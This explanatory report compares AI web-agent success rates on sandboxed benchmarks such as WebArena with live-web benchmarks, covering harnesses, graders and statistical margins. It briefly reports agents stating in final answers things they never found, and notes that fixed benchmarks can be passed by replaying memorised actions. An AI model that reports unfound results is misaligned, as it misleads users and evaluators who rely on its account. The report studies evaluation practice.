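# Performance gaps between sandboxed and live-web agent benchmarks

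## What separates a sandboxed web benchmark from a live one?

A web agent is an AI model with software that lets it read web pages and click, type and navigate in a browser. A user might ask one to reorder printer ink or find a cheap flight, and the agent works through the site page by page until it finishes or gets stuck. Researchers measure agents with benchmarks, which are fixed lists of tasks with a rule for deciding whether the agent completed each one. An agent's success rate is the share of tasks it completes under that rule.

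In a sandboxed web benchmark, the evaluators run the websites themselves, can reset them, and keep them separate from the public web. In a live benchmark, the agent visits public websites as they are on the day of the run, with whatever prices, layouts and security checks their owners have set up. People who want an agent to shop or book travel for them need it to work on live sites, so a sandbox score is useful to them only to the extent that it predicts performance there.

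### How a test runs

A test begins with an instruction in ordinary language, such as "Show me the ergonomic chair with the best rating." That example comes from *WebArena* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2023), the paper behind one of the most widely used sandboxes. The harness, the software around the model, then sends the model the current page as a screenshot, HTML code, or an accessibility tree, which is a shorter outline of the page's links, buttons and text. The model replies with a single action, such as clicking element 1582, the number the harness has given to an "Add to Cart" button. The harness carries out the action and sends the model the new page.

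The loop continues until the model issues a stop command (with an answer, if the task requires one) or reaches the step limit. A grader, which may be a program, another model or a person, then decides whether the run succeeded.

This machinery affects the score even when the websites stay the same. Step limits vary, and *WAREX* (2025), a study of agent reliability on three benchmarks, used limits of 20, 25 and 30 steps. Small changes to the prompt's wording matter too. When Zhou and colleagues told GPT-4 to stop if it believed a task was impossible, it gave up on 54.9% of the feasible tasks and completed 11.70% overall. Without that instruction, it completed 14.41%. A year later, *WorkArena* (Drouin, Gasse and colleagues, 2024) reported 25.4% on the same sandbox for a GPT-4 agent with a richer harness.

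### From recorded pages to the open web

The most controlled benchmarks, called static-trace benchmarks, use saved pages instead of a working website. For *Mind2Web* (2023), Deng, Gu and colleagues hired crowdworkers to propose and carry out tasks on 137 real websites, and saved a snapshot of the page at every step. The final dataset has 2,350 tasks. A model under test receives a snapshot and the actions so far, and predicts the next action. The prediction has no effect on the page, and the grader compares it with what the crowdworker did, so a different but valid route counts as an error. Step scores can make an agent look much better than it is. In the split with the highest scores, the best model got 52.0% of steps right but only 5.2% of whole tasks. The recordings are also tidier than the live web, because Deng and colleagues removed actions such as closing pop-up windows.

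WebArena is the standard example of the next step towards realism, a set of working sites that the evaluators host on their own machines.

Replica sites copy particular services. Garg, VanWeelden and colleagues (2025), in *REAL*, built working imitations of 11 of them, including "Omnizon" for Amazon and "Staynb" for Airbnb, and wrote 112 tasks. Prices, stock and dates never change. The agent arrives already logged in, and the builders left out CAPTCHAs and bot detection on purpose. To grade an action, a program compares the site's stored data before and after the run, while a language model marks written answers. Evaluators can also switch on trouble, for instance by slowing the network or making the Uber copy fail to find a driver. The best model in the first tests, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, completed 41.07% of the tasks. Agents reach these replicas over the ordinary internet, so REAL is a sandbox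 because its builders control the content, and not because they sealed it off. (Its maintainer, AGI Inc, now ships a second set of tasks as well, so a REAL score needs a version number.)

WorkArena tests agents on ServiceNow, a commercial platform that companies use for IT requests and other internal work. Drouin and colleagues wrote 33 tasks, which expand to 19,912 variants. The agent filters lists, fills in forms and orders laptops on a developer copy of the actual product, which the vendor hosts in the cloud. For tasks that create a record or an order, a program checks the database for the right entry. The vendor can update the product at any time, so each task comes with a scripted solution that helps the maintainers find tasks that an update has broken.

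Researchers disagree about whether WorkArena is sandboxed or live. *WebForge* (Yuan, Yin and colleagues, 2026) lists it with the controlled environments, while *WebRetriever* (Dong, Fu and colleagues, 2026) counts it as an online benchmark and *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (D'Oro, Silwal and colleagues, 2026) marks it as not sandboxed. The disagreement is reasonable because WorkArena has a sandbox's grading but, like a live site, is exposed to someone else's software updates. Researchers who put it in either category for a comparison should say which of these properties matters for that comparison.

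Live benchmarks include WebVoyager, with 643 tasks on 15 popular sites, and Online-Mind2Web, with 300 tasks on 136 sites. Their evaluators control the instructions and the grading but almost nothing about the pages.

### Inside WebArena

Zhou and colleagues chose the benchmark's sites by going through about 200 examples from their own browser histories. They built one working site for each of the four most prominent categories: a shop, a discussion forum, a code-hosting site and the back office of an online store. The shop runs on Adobe Magento, a real e-commerce platform, and lists about 90,000 products with descriptions, prices and reviews from actual online shops. The forum holds 127,390 posts sampled from Reddit. The benchmark also includes a map of the north-eastern United States, a calculator, a scratchpad, user manuals and an offline copy of English Wikipedia.

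The 812 tasks come from 241 templates. A template such as "create a Reddit account identical to my GitLab one" can produce several tasks by swapping the site names. Some tasks require the agent to find information, some to reach a particular page, and some to change the site, such as by making a purchase or adding a post. A few are impossible by design. For example, the shop lists no phone number, so an agent told to find it should answer "N/A".

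Each site runs in a Docker container, a self-contained package of code and database. To undo an agent's changes, the evaluator deletes the container and starts a fresh one from the original image, which takes between a few seconds and a minute. Zhou and colleagues did not think every task needed this, since many only involve reading pages. Kerboua, Pesaran Zadeh and colleagues (2026), in *WebArena-Pro*, object that without a reset, changes from one task carry over and can contaminate the next. Their successor benchmark has 20 applications and 300 tasks, and restores the starting state before every task.

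Logging in is not part of the test. A stored cookie signs the agent in to an account with a history (the shopper has placed more than 35 orders over two years), and the prompt also points to a page that lists all the account names and passwords.

For tasks that ask a question, the grader checks for an exact match or required words, or, where the phrasing can vary, uses GPT-4 to judge whether the answer is equivalent to the key. For tasks that change something, a program inspects the site. For example, if the task is to post a question about needing a car in New York, the program finds the newest post and checks that it is in the right forum and contains the right words. The agent's steps don't affect the grade. These checks had faults, and the survey *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) recommends WebArena Verified, an audited edition that keeps the sites and repairs the instructions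 and graders.

GPT-4 had the best result in the original paper, 14.41%, while five computer science students scored 78.24% on a sample of 170 tasks. Introductions still cite these numbers, but they are long out of date as a description of what agents can do. The review *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026) records that one specialised enterprise agent reached 61.7% within about eighteen months. On all 812 tasks of the audited edition, *NorthCUA Technical Report* (2026) gives 73.9% for its own best model and 71.6% for Kimi-K3, and the NorthCUA model completed 274 of the 374 tasks that change something on a site. The repairs mean that 14.41% and 73.9% are not strictly comparable, but corrected answer keys can't plausibly account for a rise of that size. Agents have more room to improve on WebArena-Pro's new applications, where Kerboua and colleagues report a top score of 62.3%, shared by agents running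 GPT 6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5.

### One order in two shops

An agent told to find and order the best-rated ergonomic chair could attempt the task in WebArena's shop or in a real online store.

| Stage | WebArena's shop | A live shop |
|---|---|---|
| Arrival | The home page opens with nothing in front of it | A consent banner may cover the page, and the site may show a CAPTCHA or refuse the visitor |
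| Login | A cookie has already signed the agent in | There is a login form, perhaps with a code sent to a phone |
| Search | The layout and the 90,000 products are the same on every run | The layout can change overnight or differ between visitors, and results may load late |
| Choice | The best-rated chair is always the same chair | New reviews can change the right answer, and the chair can sell out |
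| Checkout | The order costs nothing and a reset removes it | The order charges a card and somebody ships a chair |
| Grading | A program looks up the order on the site | The evaluator usually has no access to the shop's records, so a model or a person judges from screenshots and the agent's actions |

Some of these differences make the agent's task harder. The agent may have to dismiss a consent banner, or the site may block it from making a purchase. Other differences affect only the measurement. If new reviews change which chair is rated highest, an agent that correctly picks the new one will fail against last month's answer key. A lenient judge, on the other hand, can raise the live score. So a lower live score doesn't by itself show that the agent handled the live web worse.

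### The gap and the relative drop

The gap is the sandbox success rate minus the live success rate, in percentage points. The relative drop is the gap divided by the sandbox success rate.

An agent that completes 60% of tasks in a sandbox and 45% live has a gap of 15 points and a relative drop of 15/60, or 25%. A weaker agent that goes from 30% to 15% has the same gap but a relative drop of 50%. The relative drop is better for comparing agents of different strength if the live web mostly adds hurdles unrelated to the task, such as banners and logins. If both agents get past these hurdles three times in four, the stronger one falls from 60% to 45% and the weaker one from 30% to 22.5%. Both then have a relative drop of 25%, but the stronger agent's gap is 15 points and the weaker agent's is 7.5.

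With 300 sandboxed tasks and 300 live ones, a measured gap of 15 points has a 95% margin of error of roughly 8 points either way, assuming the tasks are independent. D'Oro and colleagues point out that tasks on the same site tend to succeed or fail together, which makes the true margin wider.

### Repeatability against realism

Zhou and colleagues kept WebArena off the live web because CAPTCHAs, unpredictable edits and configuration changes would prevent a fair comparison of systems over time. Yuan and colleagues cite one count in which 12% of a sample of Mind2Web tasks had expired within a year, and another in which nearly half of the original tasks were outdated within two years. Site changes disrupt some tasks more than others. *WebChoreArena* (2025), a set of tedious data-gathering tasks, uses WebArena's sites because product listings and review counts change too often on real ones, but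 accepts that general navigation needs testing on the real web. Garg and colleagues note that an agent on a production site can spend money and alter records, and that outside evaluators cannot make such a site run out of stock on request.

The effect of what a sandbox leaves out is harder to measure. Yuan and colleagues call controlled environments unrealistically "clean", with no pop-ups, cookie dialogs or network delays, and say that this overstates how robust agents are. That seems likely, but they infer it from what the environments lack. Measuring the size of the effect requires experiments that add those features back.

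A less obvious drawback of fixed sites is that an agent can succeed on them from memory. D'Oro and colleagues recorded a frontier model's successful runs and replayed the same clicks and keystrokes with a script of about one megabyte that took no input from the screen. On OSWorld, a desktop benchmark, the script scored 71.1% and the model 70.6%. The script can match the model because one recorded success can be replayed indefinitely in a deterministic environment. If a model completes a task with probability *p*, the chance that at least one of *k* recorded attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*, which is 92% for five attempts at *p* = 0.4. When the team varied the data, the visual theme and the starting screen in a benchmark of their own, the model scored 45.7% and the script 6.9%. They tested desktop and mobile software, but the same calculation applies to any web sandbox that starts each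 task from one fixed state.

Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *"LLM Agent Performance" Is Not a Single Evaluation Target*, compare the controlled test to a wind tunnel, where engineers hold the airflow constant so that they can compare two wings. The result applies to those conditions and may not hold under others. On this view, a sandbox is the right place to test which of two models is better, and live pages are a legitimate place to test a complete product. Whether a score carries over from one to the other is a separate question, which they propose to answer by running the same agent under several conditions declared in advance, such as the live web and a frozen snapshot.

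## What do published scores show side by side?

The gap between published sandboxed and live-web scores can be large in either direction or close to zero, depending on the pair of benchmarks. The scores therefore don't establish whether agents do worse on the live web.

OpenAI tested Operator, the browser agent it launched in January 2025, in both settings. *Computer-Using Agent* (OpenAI, 2025) reports that it completed 58.1% of tasks on the sandboxed WebArena and 87.0% on WebVoyager, which uses live sites such as Amazon and GitHub. The gap, sandbox minus live, is −28.9 points. OpenAI attributes this to most WebVoyager tasks being relatively simple. According to *CUA eval extra information* (OpenAI, 2025), both tests used the same browser, one attempt per task and a limit of 200 steps. The WebArena prompt also contained tips for each site, such as where the store's back office keeps its sales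 reports. On WebVoyager the model received only the question, so extra help can't explain its higher score there.

The gap almost disappears on another live benchmark, Online-Mind2Web. In *An Illusion of Progress?*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2025) ran Operator on the benchmark's 300 tasks. Human graders passed 61.3% of the runs, 3.2 points above Operator's WebArena score. WebJudge, the team's automatic grader, passed 58.3% of the same runs, 0.2 points above the WebArena score.

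### Agents with scores in both settings

According to second-hand accounts of its 2026 launch, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 67.3% on the sandboxed WebArena Verified and 92.8% on Online-Mind2Web, which uses live sites. The agent could use both the page's code and screenshots in the sandbox but only screenshots on the live sites, so the better-equipped runs again scored lower. In *Fara-1.5*, Awadallah, Gupta and colleagues (2026) ran the same model in their own harness to generate training data for smaller agents, and it scored 83.4% on Online-Mind2Web.

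Other pairs show the opposite. AgentOccam, which was the best open-source agent on WebArena in May 2025, completed 45.7% of that benchmark's tasks with GPT-4o. In *WebDS*, Hsu, Yam and colleagues (2026) ran it unaltered on a set of web-based data-science tasks, and it completed 4.8%. The NorthCUA report lists a score of 71.6% on WebArena Verified for Kimi K3, an open-weight model. The leaderboard figures in Han (2026), *WebFovea*, put the model's human-verified score on the live benchmark WebRetriever at 28%.

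The table lists these pairs and adds Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Xue and colleagues reprint that model's WebArena results from AgentRewardBench, a collection of graded agent runs. Where a source doesn't describe its WebArena grading, we assume it used the benchmark's own checks. A negative gap means the live score is higher.

| Agent and date | Sandboxed score | Harness; grader | Live score | Harness; grader | Gap |
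|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator, January 2025 | WebArena 58.1% | Operator's browser with site tips; benchmark's checks | WebVoyager 87.0% | Operator's browser, no tips; GPT-4o | −28.9 |
| Operator, 2025 | WebArena 58.1% | As above | Online-Mind2Web 61.3% | Operator; people | −3.2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 2025 | WebArena 55.1% | AgentRewardBench runs; people | Online-Mind2Web 56.3% | Anthropic's computer-use agent; people | −1.2 |
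| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 2025 | WebArena 30.8% | Same runs; benchmark's checks | Online-Mind2Web 56.3% | As above | −25.5 |
| GPT-4o, 2025–26 | WebArena 45.7% | AgentOccam; benchmark's checks | WebDS 4.8% | AgentOccam; language model | +40.9 |
| GPT-5.4, 2026 | WebArena Verified 67.3% | Page code and screenshots; benchmark's checks | Online-Mind2Web 92.8% | Screenshots only; grader unclear | −25.5 |
| GPT-5.4, 2026 | WebArena Verified 67.3% | As above | Online-Mind2Web 83.4% | Fara-1.5 harness; WebJudge | −16.1 |
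| Kimi K3, 2026 | WebArena Verified 71.6% | As in the NorthCUA report; benchmark's checks | WebRetriever 28% | Kimi Agent; people | +43.6 |

Whether the gap is positive or negative depends on the live benchmark. Every pair with WebVoyager or Online-Mind2Web is negative, and the pairs with WebDS and WebRetriever are strongly positive. GPT-5.4 and Kimi K3 are only about four points apart in the sandbox, yet one scores 92.8% on live sites and the other 28%. Two models that close in the sandbox seem unlikely to differ that much in how they handle live pages, so most of the difference probably comes from the tasks in the two live benchmarks.

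The Claude rows show how much the gap can depend on the grader. WebArena's own checks passed 30.8% of the runs and human graders passed 55.1% of the same runs, so the choice of grader changes the gap by 24 points. Both percentages are consistent with a sample of about 78 tasks, so neither is precise. Using the same model's 41.07% on REAL's replica sites instead would give a gap of −15.2 points.

The newest models tend to have scores for only one setting. The WebArena-Pro results for GPT 6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, for example, come from hosted applications. For live sites, Yutori's *Computer-use leaderboards*, a vendor's copy of official rankings from August 2026, put an agent called Hark first on Online-Mind2Web with a human-graded 97.7%, but list no sandboxed web score for it. On the sandboxed WebArena Verified, models like Kimi K3 still score in the low seventies. From these last two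 benchmarks alone, a reader would conclude that the live web is easier for agents.

### WebVoyager and Online-Mind2Web

WebVoyager has 643 tasks in which agents find or compare information on 15 well-known sites, including Booking.com, Google Flights, BBC News and Wolfram Alpha. Its creators modified tasks from Mind2Web and prompted a language model to write more like them. The standard grader is also a language model, which uses screenshots and the agent's final answer.

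Teams don't all run the same version. OpenAI removed 35 broken tasks and warned that its result might not be comparable with earlier ones, since other teams had removed different tasks at different times. *Surfer 2* (2025), which describes another computer-use agent, used 590 tasks and replaced the single judge with a majority vote of three GPT-4o calls. It also routed traffic through changing IP addresses to avoid blocking, and sent every task that depended on Google to Bing.

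Xue and colleagues built Online-Mind2Web because they doubted the scores of nearly 90% that developers were reporting on WebVoyager. Nearly half of the Mind2Web tasks they checked had expired, so their 300 tasks consist of 167 originals, 24 rewritten ones, 34 from a smaller live benchmark and 75 new ones for high-traffic sites. By the number of steps a person needs, 83 are easy (up to five steps), 143 are medium and 74 are hard (eleven or more). The team started each run on a specified site and instructed the agent not to use Google Search. At least two people graded every run from the screenshots and actions, and a third resolved disagreements.

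Agents in these live-web tests faced less blocking than a customer's agent would. Xue and colleagues left out sites with strong bot protection because no agent could complete tasks there. Awadallah and colleagues, who used both benchmarks, ran their browser sessions on a service that reduces blocking, then reran the tasks that sites still blocked.

Agents scored much lower on Online-Mind2Web than on WebVoyager. Operator scored 87.0% on WebVoyager but 61.3% on Online-Mind2Web. Browser Use, an open-source agent whose developers had claimed 89% on WebVoyager, scored 30.0% on Online-Mind2Web, slightly below SeeAct, a simple agent from early 2024.

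Both benchmarks use live sites, so these drops in score can't measure the effect of moving from a sandbox to the live web. Xue and colleagues attribute them to WebVoyager's easy tasks, narrow range of sites and lenient grading. To test the first explanation, they wrote a deliberately naive agent that types a query into Google, opens a result and looks for the answer there without operating the site. It solved 51% of 100 sampled WebVoyager tasks but only 22% of 100 from Online-Mind2Web. That difference of 29 points, plus or minus about 13, is roughly the size of Operator's drop.

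Operator's results by difficulty fit the same explanation. It completed 83.1% of the easy Online-Mind2Web tasks, close to its WebVoyager score, and did much worse on longer ones. Wrong or missing filters and sort orders made up 57.7% of its errors. An agent could also make these errors in WebArena's sandboxed shopping site.

Grading probably accounts for part of the fall too. Browser Use's 89% came from WebVoyager's judge, which considers the agent's final answer. Agents sometimes state things in that answer that they never found, so the OSU NLP Group, which runs the Online-Mind2Web leaderboard, tells teams not to give it to WebJudge. The group also ranks human-graded and automatically graded results separately.

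Awadallah and colleagues found that newer agents also do worse on Online-Mind2Web. They scored their own runs with each benchmark's official automatic judge and took Operator's scores from published results. For o3 and GPT-5, the harness overlaid labels on the page elements the model could act on.

| Agent | WebVoyager | Online-Mind2Web | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fara-7B | 73.5% | 34.1% | 39.4 |
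| o3, labelled screenshots | 79.3% | 55.4% | 23.9 |
| Operator | 87.0% | 58.3% | 28.7 |
| GPT-5, labelled screenshots | 90.6% | 57.7% | 32.9 |
| Fara1.5-27B | 89.3% | 72.3% | 17.0 |
| GPT-5.4, Fara-1.5 harness | 93.4% | 83.4% | 10.0 |

GPT-5 and Fara1.5-27B are nearly tied on WebVoyager but almost 15 points apart on Online-Mind2Web, so a high WebVoyager score is a poor predictor of performance even on other live sites. On a third live benchmark, Awadallah and colleagues' own WebTailBench, the GPT-5.4 agent reached the correct final state in 57.4% of tasks. Live scores for the same model in the same harness thus range from 57.4% to 93.4%. A sandbox score of 75% could be about 18 points higher or lower than the live score, depending on the live benchmark used.

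### WebDS

The drop from WebVoyager to WebDS is even steeper. WebDS has 870 tasks on 29 data-heavy sites, including those of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and Our World in Data. A typical task is to find figures on one or more sites, download and analyse them, and write up the result. Hsu and colleagues report that Browser Use with GPT-4o scored 81.1% on WebVoyager and 13.2% on WebDS. Their results table gives 12.9% for that agent on WebDS and 13.2% for Browser Use with Qwen2.5-72B, but the discrepancy is too small to affect the comparison. With GPT-5.1, Browser Use reached 22.2% on WebDS. Six people with data-science experience, working for up to 30 minutes per task, averaged about 90%.

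It's less clear whether the WebDS results are live or sandboxed. In the first version of *WebDS* (Hsu, Yam and colleagues, 2025), all 29 sites run as local copies in Docker containers. The 2026 version describes one track on live sites and another on hosted copies of only some of them, and it labels its main results as live. The 13.2% result appears in both versions. The live label also doesn't fully fit, because the shop and forum in WebDS are the ones from WebArena, which is sandboxed.

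The 81.1% score came from the live web, so the drop to the WebDS score isn't evidence that agents do worse on the live web than in a sandbox. If the WebDS runs were also live, neither score is from a sandbox. If they used hosted copies, the live score is 68 points higher than the sandboxed one.

AgentOccam's results are the best evidence that the tasks are responsible. The agent completed 45.7% of WebArena's tasks but 2.2% of those in the WebDS category for e-commerce and forums (the rounding suggests one task out of about 45). That category includes WebArena's shop, and the main change was the kind of work the agent had to do there.

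Hsu and colleagues also reviewed 764 failed runs by hand. In 40.2% the agent misused or ignored information it had reached, and in 28.8% it misunderstood the request. Only 4.4% failed because the agent went to the wrong page or dataset, and 2.1% because it didn't notice whether an action on the page had worked. The failure categories don't include blocking or pop-ups. An agent with these weaknesses would probably also do badly on a perfect offline copy of the same sites.

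### WebRetriever

WebRetriever covers more of the live web than any of these benchmarks, with 1,550 tasks on 800 sites from many industries and regions. Dong and colleagues divide it into three protocols. Protocol I tests whether an agent can reach the right page. Protocol II gives the agent a written guide to operating the site. Protocol III, which has only 100 tasks, requires the agent to navigate the site and return the correct answer.

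In the original human-graded tests, an agent running Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest on all three protocols, with 37.1%, 45.2% and 21.0%. The written guides seem to add about eight points, which is how much scores changed when Dong and colleagues added them to Protocol I or removed them from Protocol II. Extracting the answer was a bigger obstacle. On Protocol III, the Gemini agent reached the right page in 43% of runs, but roughly half of those ended without a correct answer.

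Scores have risen since. On the human-verified Protocol III leaderboard that Han reproduces, Claude Opus 4.8 is first with 47% and Kimi K3 is second with 28%. The top score is still far below the 97.7% on Online-Mind2Web, although both benchmarks use live sites and both scores come from human graders.

Han's agent, WebFovea, came second in a 2026 competition based on Protocol III. It scored 57.0 out of 100, but on hidden tasks, so the result isn't directly comparable with the leaderboard. Han entered four versions, all running Claude Opus 4.6, and the score rose from 31.0 to 57.0. Apart from random variation between runs, the gain came entirely from changes to the harness.

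One fault in the starting code put every click at three-quarters of its intended coordinates, because the service running the model shrank each screenshot before the model saw it. A version that fixed this and some smaller problems solved 20 of 24 practice tasks, up from 8. The misplaced clicks would have caused failures in a sandbox too. Other faults had more to do with real sites. For example, some charts embedded from another site ignored ordinary clicks, and Han had to write a workaround. Comparing the first version's 31.0 with a good sandbox score would therefore have attributed to the live web a loss that was largely due to the harness.

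### What a fair comparison must hold fixed

An evaluator can attribute a gap to the live web only if the sandboxed and live runs use the same tasks, model, harness, grader, step budget and date.

The tasks are the hardest to match, because the same instruction has to make sense on both a live site and a hosted one. Scores from two unrelated benchmarks are therefore not comparable. A comparison needs a copy of the live site, or at least a site of the same kind with equivalent tasks.

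Changing the harness can change the same model's score, as GPT-5.4's 92.8% and 83.4% on Online-Mind2Web suggest. Awadallah and colleagues barred their version from using elaborate web addresses to skip steps, because they wanted it to demonstrate clicking and typing to smaller models. Prompts can also affect scores. In a small trial on a live venue-hire site, OpenAI found that Operator succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts with a plain request and in 8 of 10 when the request spelled out the hours and mentioned the site's filters. OpenAI included such tips in its WebArena runs but not in its WebVoyager runs.

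Using a common grader means applying the same standard to the same kind of evidence in sandboxed and live-web benchmarks. Database checks rarely work for live sites. People can grade both kinds of benchmark, but this costs money.

The step budget matters most for agents that explore. On the Online-Mind2Web tasks it completed, Operator used 2.6 times as many steps as a person, and it spent up to 44 minutes on the hardest ones. Many of its runs produced more than 100 screenshots. A budget of 30 steps, the highest in *WAREX*, would have cut those runs off.

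Live sites and the benchmarks themselves also change between test dates. The maintainers of Online-Mind2Web and WebRetriever promise to replace expired tasks with new ones of similar difficulty, so a score from 2026 may cover a slightly different test from one in 2025. Han found that some of WebRetriever's public reference answers no longer matched the live sites. Running both tests in a comparison during the same week would avoid most of these problems.

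None of the pairs in the first table meets all six conditions. The closest is probably the AgentOccam pair, which used the same model and an unaltered harness on WebArena and WebDS, but the tasks had almost nothing in common.

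## What happens when the same agent is tested in both settings?

Some research teams have run the same agent in a sandbox and on live sites, so differences between models can't explain any gap in scores. The results are mixed. GPT-5 completed 48.3% of tedious data-gathering tasks in a sandbox and 31.4% on live sites. In another team's tests, GPT-5.4 did slightly better on Online-Mind2Web's live sites than on sandboxed ones. The experiments differ mainly in how closely the live tasks match the sandboxed ones, and the match is closest in the oldest experiment.

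### WebShop's agents on Amazon and eBay

*WebShop* (2022) describes a sandboxed online shop stocked with products copied from Amazon. Each instruction describes an item, such as white blackout shades that are 66 inches wide, 66 inches high and easy to install. The agent has to find a matching product, choose the right options and buy it. A program scores the purchase out of 100 for its type, attributes, options and price, and the success rate counts only purchases with full marks.

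The developers tested three simple agents. One followed a fixed rule of searching for the exact words of the instruction and buying the first result. Another had learned to write search queries and choose links by imitating 1,012 human shopping sessions. The third was a copy of the second, trained further by trial and error. All three attempted 500 instructions in the sandbox. The team then sampled 100 test instructions and ran the agents on Amazon and eBay with no extra training.

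These agents could only read pages in WebShop's format, so the team wrote a translator. At each step, it fetched the Amazon page, extracted details such as the title, price and options, and rebuilt them as a WebShop page. The translator turned only the agent's searches and product clicks into requests to Amazon. When the agent selected a size or pressed "buy", the translator recorded the choice for scoring and sent nothing to the site.

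| Shopper | WebShop | Amazon | eBay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule | 9.6% | 19% | 7% |
| Imitation | 29.1% | 27% | 21% |
| Imitation, then trial and error | 28.7% | 25% | 21% |
| Crowdworkers | 50.0% | 65% | 40% |

The imitating agent's gap is 2.1 points on Amazon and 8.1 points on eBay. With only 100 live attempts per site, each figure has a margin of error of 9 or 10 points, so neither clearly differs from zero. The grading may also have hidden part of a drop, because people scored the live runs by hand. Rescoring some of the sandbox runs by hand raised the marks from 74.9 to 76.3 for ordinary crowdworkers and from 81.5 to 89.9 for the best ones, because people accepted synonyms that the program missed.

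The fixed rule roughly doubled its success rate on Amazon, which the developers attribute to Amazon's better search engine. It did worse on eBay, which doesn't allow some of the goods that WebShop sells, such as food, and where searches sometimes returned nothing for a long query. The crowdworkers' success rate was also 25 points lower on eBay than on Amazon, a larger difference than any agent showed between the sandbox and a live shop. A shop's stock and search engine can evidently matter more than whether it is live.

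Because of the translator, the agents never saw Amazon's layout, a consent banner or a checkout. The small gaps are therefore evidence that the agents could handle unfamiliar products and a different search engine, but not that they could operate the real pages.

In 2024, SeeAct's developers tested the simple agent, which narrowly beat Browser Use on Online-Mind2Web, on Mind2Web tasks using live sites and recorded pages rather than a sandbox. It completed more tasks on the live sites, where an agent can finish by a different route from the crowdworker's. The higher live score therefore mostly reflects the strict grading of static-trace benchmarks, and it can't show how moving from a working sandbox to the live web would affect an agent's performance.

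### WebChoreArena's chores on live sites

The most direct evidence that language-model agents do worse on live sites is in an appendix to *WebChoreArena*. A University of Tokyo team wrote the benchmark's 532 tedious tasks for WebArena's sandboxed sites, using 117 templates. One task is to add up the comments on the top 40 posts in a forum, and another is to find pricing rules on one page and apply them to an order on a different page. Eight students attempted one task per template and got 50.2% right. Their mistakes were mostly oversights, such as miscounting or missing an instruction.

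The team then wrote 70 tasks for real websites and ran three models on them. The sandbox scores come from runs limited to 50 steps in BrowserGym, a common open-source harness. The live runs presumably used BrowserGym too.

| Model | Sandbox (532 tasks) | Live (70 tasks) | Gap in points | Approximate 95% interval | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 3.4% | 5.7% | −2.3 | −8 to 3 | – |
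| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 36.8% | 24.3% | 12.5 | 2 to 23 | 34% |
| GPT-5 | 48.3% | 31.4% | 16.9 | 5 to 29 | 35% |

The intervals come from the usual formula for the difference between two proportions. The margin of error is 1.96 × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)/*n*₁ + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)/*n*₂), where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the success rates and *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the numbers of tasks. For GPT-5 the margin is 11.7 points, mostly due to the small number of live tasks.

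The true intervals are wider because tasks that share a template or a live site tend to succeed or fail together. A slightly wider interval for Gemini would include zero.

The two stronger models attempted the same 70 live tasks, so their similar relative drops of 34% and 35% don't independently confirm each other. If those tasks were unusually difficult, both models would have scored lower for the same reason. The close match is also partly luck, since GPT-5's relative drop could plausibly be anywhere from about 7% to 55%.

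GPT-4o's higher live score is weak evidence about how the two settings compare. It solved four of 70 live tasks, when its sandbox success rate of 3.4% would predict two or three. An agent with a true success rate of 3.4% would solve four or more about one time in five. GPT-4o's sandbox score was also so low that its live score could not have been much lower.

The two stronger models probably did score lower on the live web. It's harder to say how much of the drop the live web caused, because the live tasks were similar to the sandboxed ones but not the same. The Tokyo team doesn't name the live sites or the grader, and it doesn't report a human score on the 70 tasks, which would show whether they were harder. The sandboxed agents also had written tips for each site, which the live agents may have lacked.

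Even a modest difference in task difficulty could matter. GPT-4o scored 42.8% on WebArena's original tasks but at most 6.8% on WebChoreArena's, although both benchmarks use the same sandboxed sites. Changing the tasks caused the entire 36-point drop. A difference in difficulty that changed scores by half as much would account for GPT-5's whole gap.

In the sandbox, GPT-5 lost count of forum posts, answered before it had looked at every page, and forgot to sort lists by date. Agents would make more of these mistakes if the live sites had longer lists of products or reviews, so live chores could be harder even without pop-ups or security checks. Finding the right page was much less of a problem in the sandbox. Even GPT-4o reached the required page in 56% to 81% of tasks, depending on the site, but completed only 2% to 6% of them.

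The team mentions that many sites blocked the agents' actions during the live runs, and that frequent changes to content made the results hard to verify. A customer's agent would also face blocking, but changing content may only be a fault in the measurement, since it can leave the answer key out of date. Chores are especially prone to this because so many of them require an exact number.

The team gives no figures for either problem. GPT-5 failed 48 of the 70 live tasks, and its live score would match its sandbox score if 12 of those failures were successes marked wrong by mistake. For Gemini, the figure is 9 of 53 failures. Those are large numbers of mistakes, so outdated answers alone probably don't explain the whole drop, though outdated answers and harder tasks together might.

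### GPT-5.4 and the Fara models

The Fara-1.5 paper, by contrast, reports lower scores in the sandbox than on the live web. The GPT-5.4 agent that Awadallah and colleagues used to generate training data completed 79.4% of tasks on six sandboxed sites. It scored 83.4% on Online-Mind2Web and 93.4% on WebVoyager, so the sandbox-minus-live gaps are −4.0 and −14.0 points.

The six sites cover email, calendars, media streaming, machine-learning experiments, marketplaces and scheduling. The team recorded people using each kind of service and gave the recordings to a coding agent, which built a working copy with its own database. Human reviewers then sent each copy back for corrections, usually three to five times. The sites' data is consistent. For example, the email site is the inbox of an employee at a small IT firm, with recurring colleagues and matching calendar invitations.

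The team built these sites for tasks that are unsafe or impossible for an agent to practise on the live web, including state-changing tasks such as sending an email. On live sites, the team barred the GPT-5.4 agent from irreversible actions such as creating an account or posting on a forum. The sandboxed tasks could therefore require actions that were barred in the live ones.

The grading differed too. For a sandboxed task that changes something, a program lists every difference between the database before and after the run, and a language model checks that the agent made the intended change and no other. The live benchmarks' graders have no database to inspect, so they might miss the kind of mistake the sandbox check would catch, such as sending the right email but also deleting another.

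Besides rerunning tasks that sites had blocked, Awadallah and colleagues updated time-sensitive tasks so that agents didn't fail because a travel date had passed. Both steps make sense if the aim is to compare models, but they made blocking and task expiry less likely to lower the live scores.

A different live benchmark reverses the result. The same agent's 57.4% on WebTailBench gives a gap of 22 points.

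Even with one sandbox and one live benchmark, the sign of the gap can change from agent to agent:

| Agent | Six sandboxed sites | Online-Mind2Web | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fara-7B | 18.8% | 34.1% | −15.3 |
| Fara1.5-9B | 71.8% | 63.4% | 8.4 |
| GPT-5.4 agent | 79.4% | 83.4% | −4.0 |

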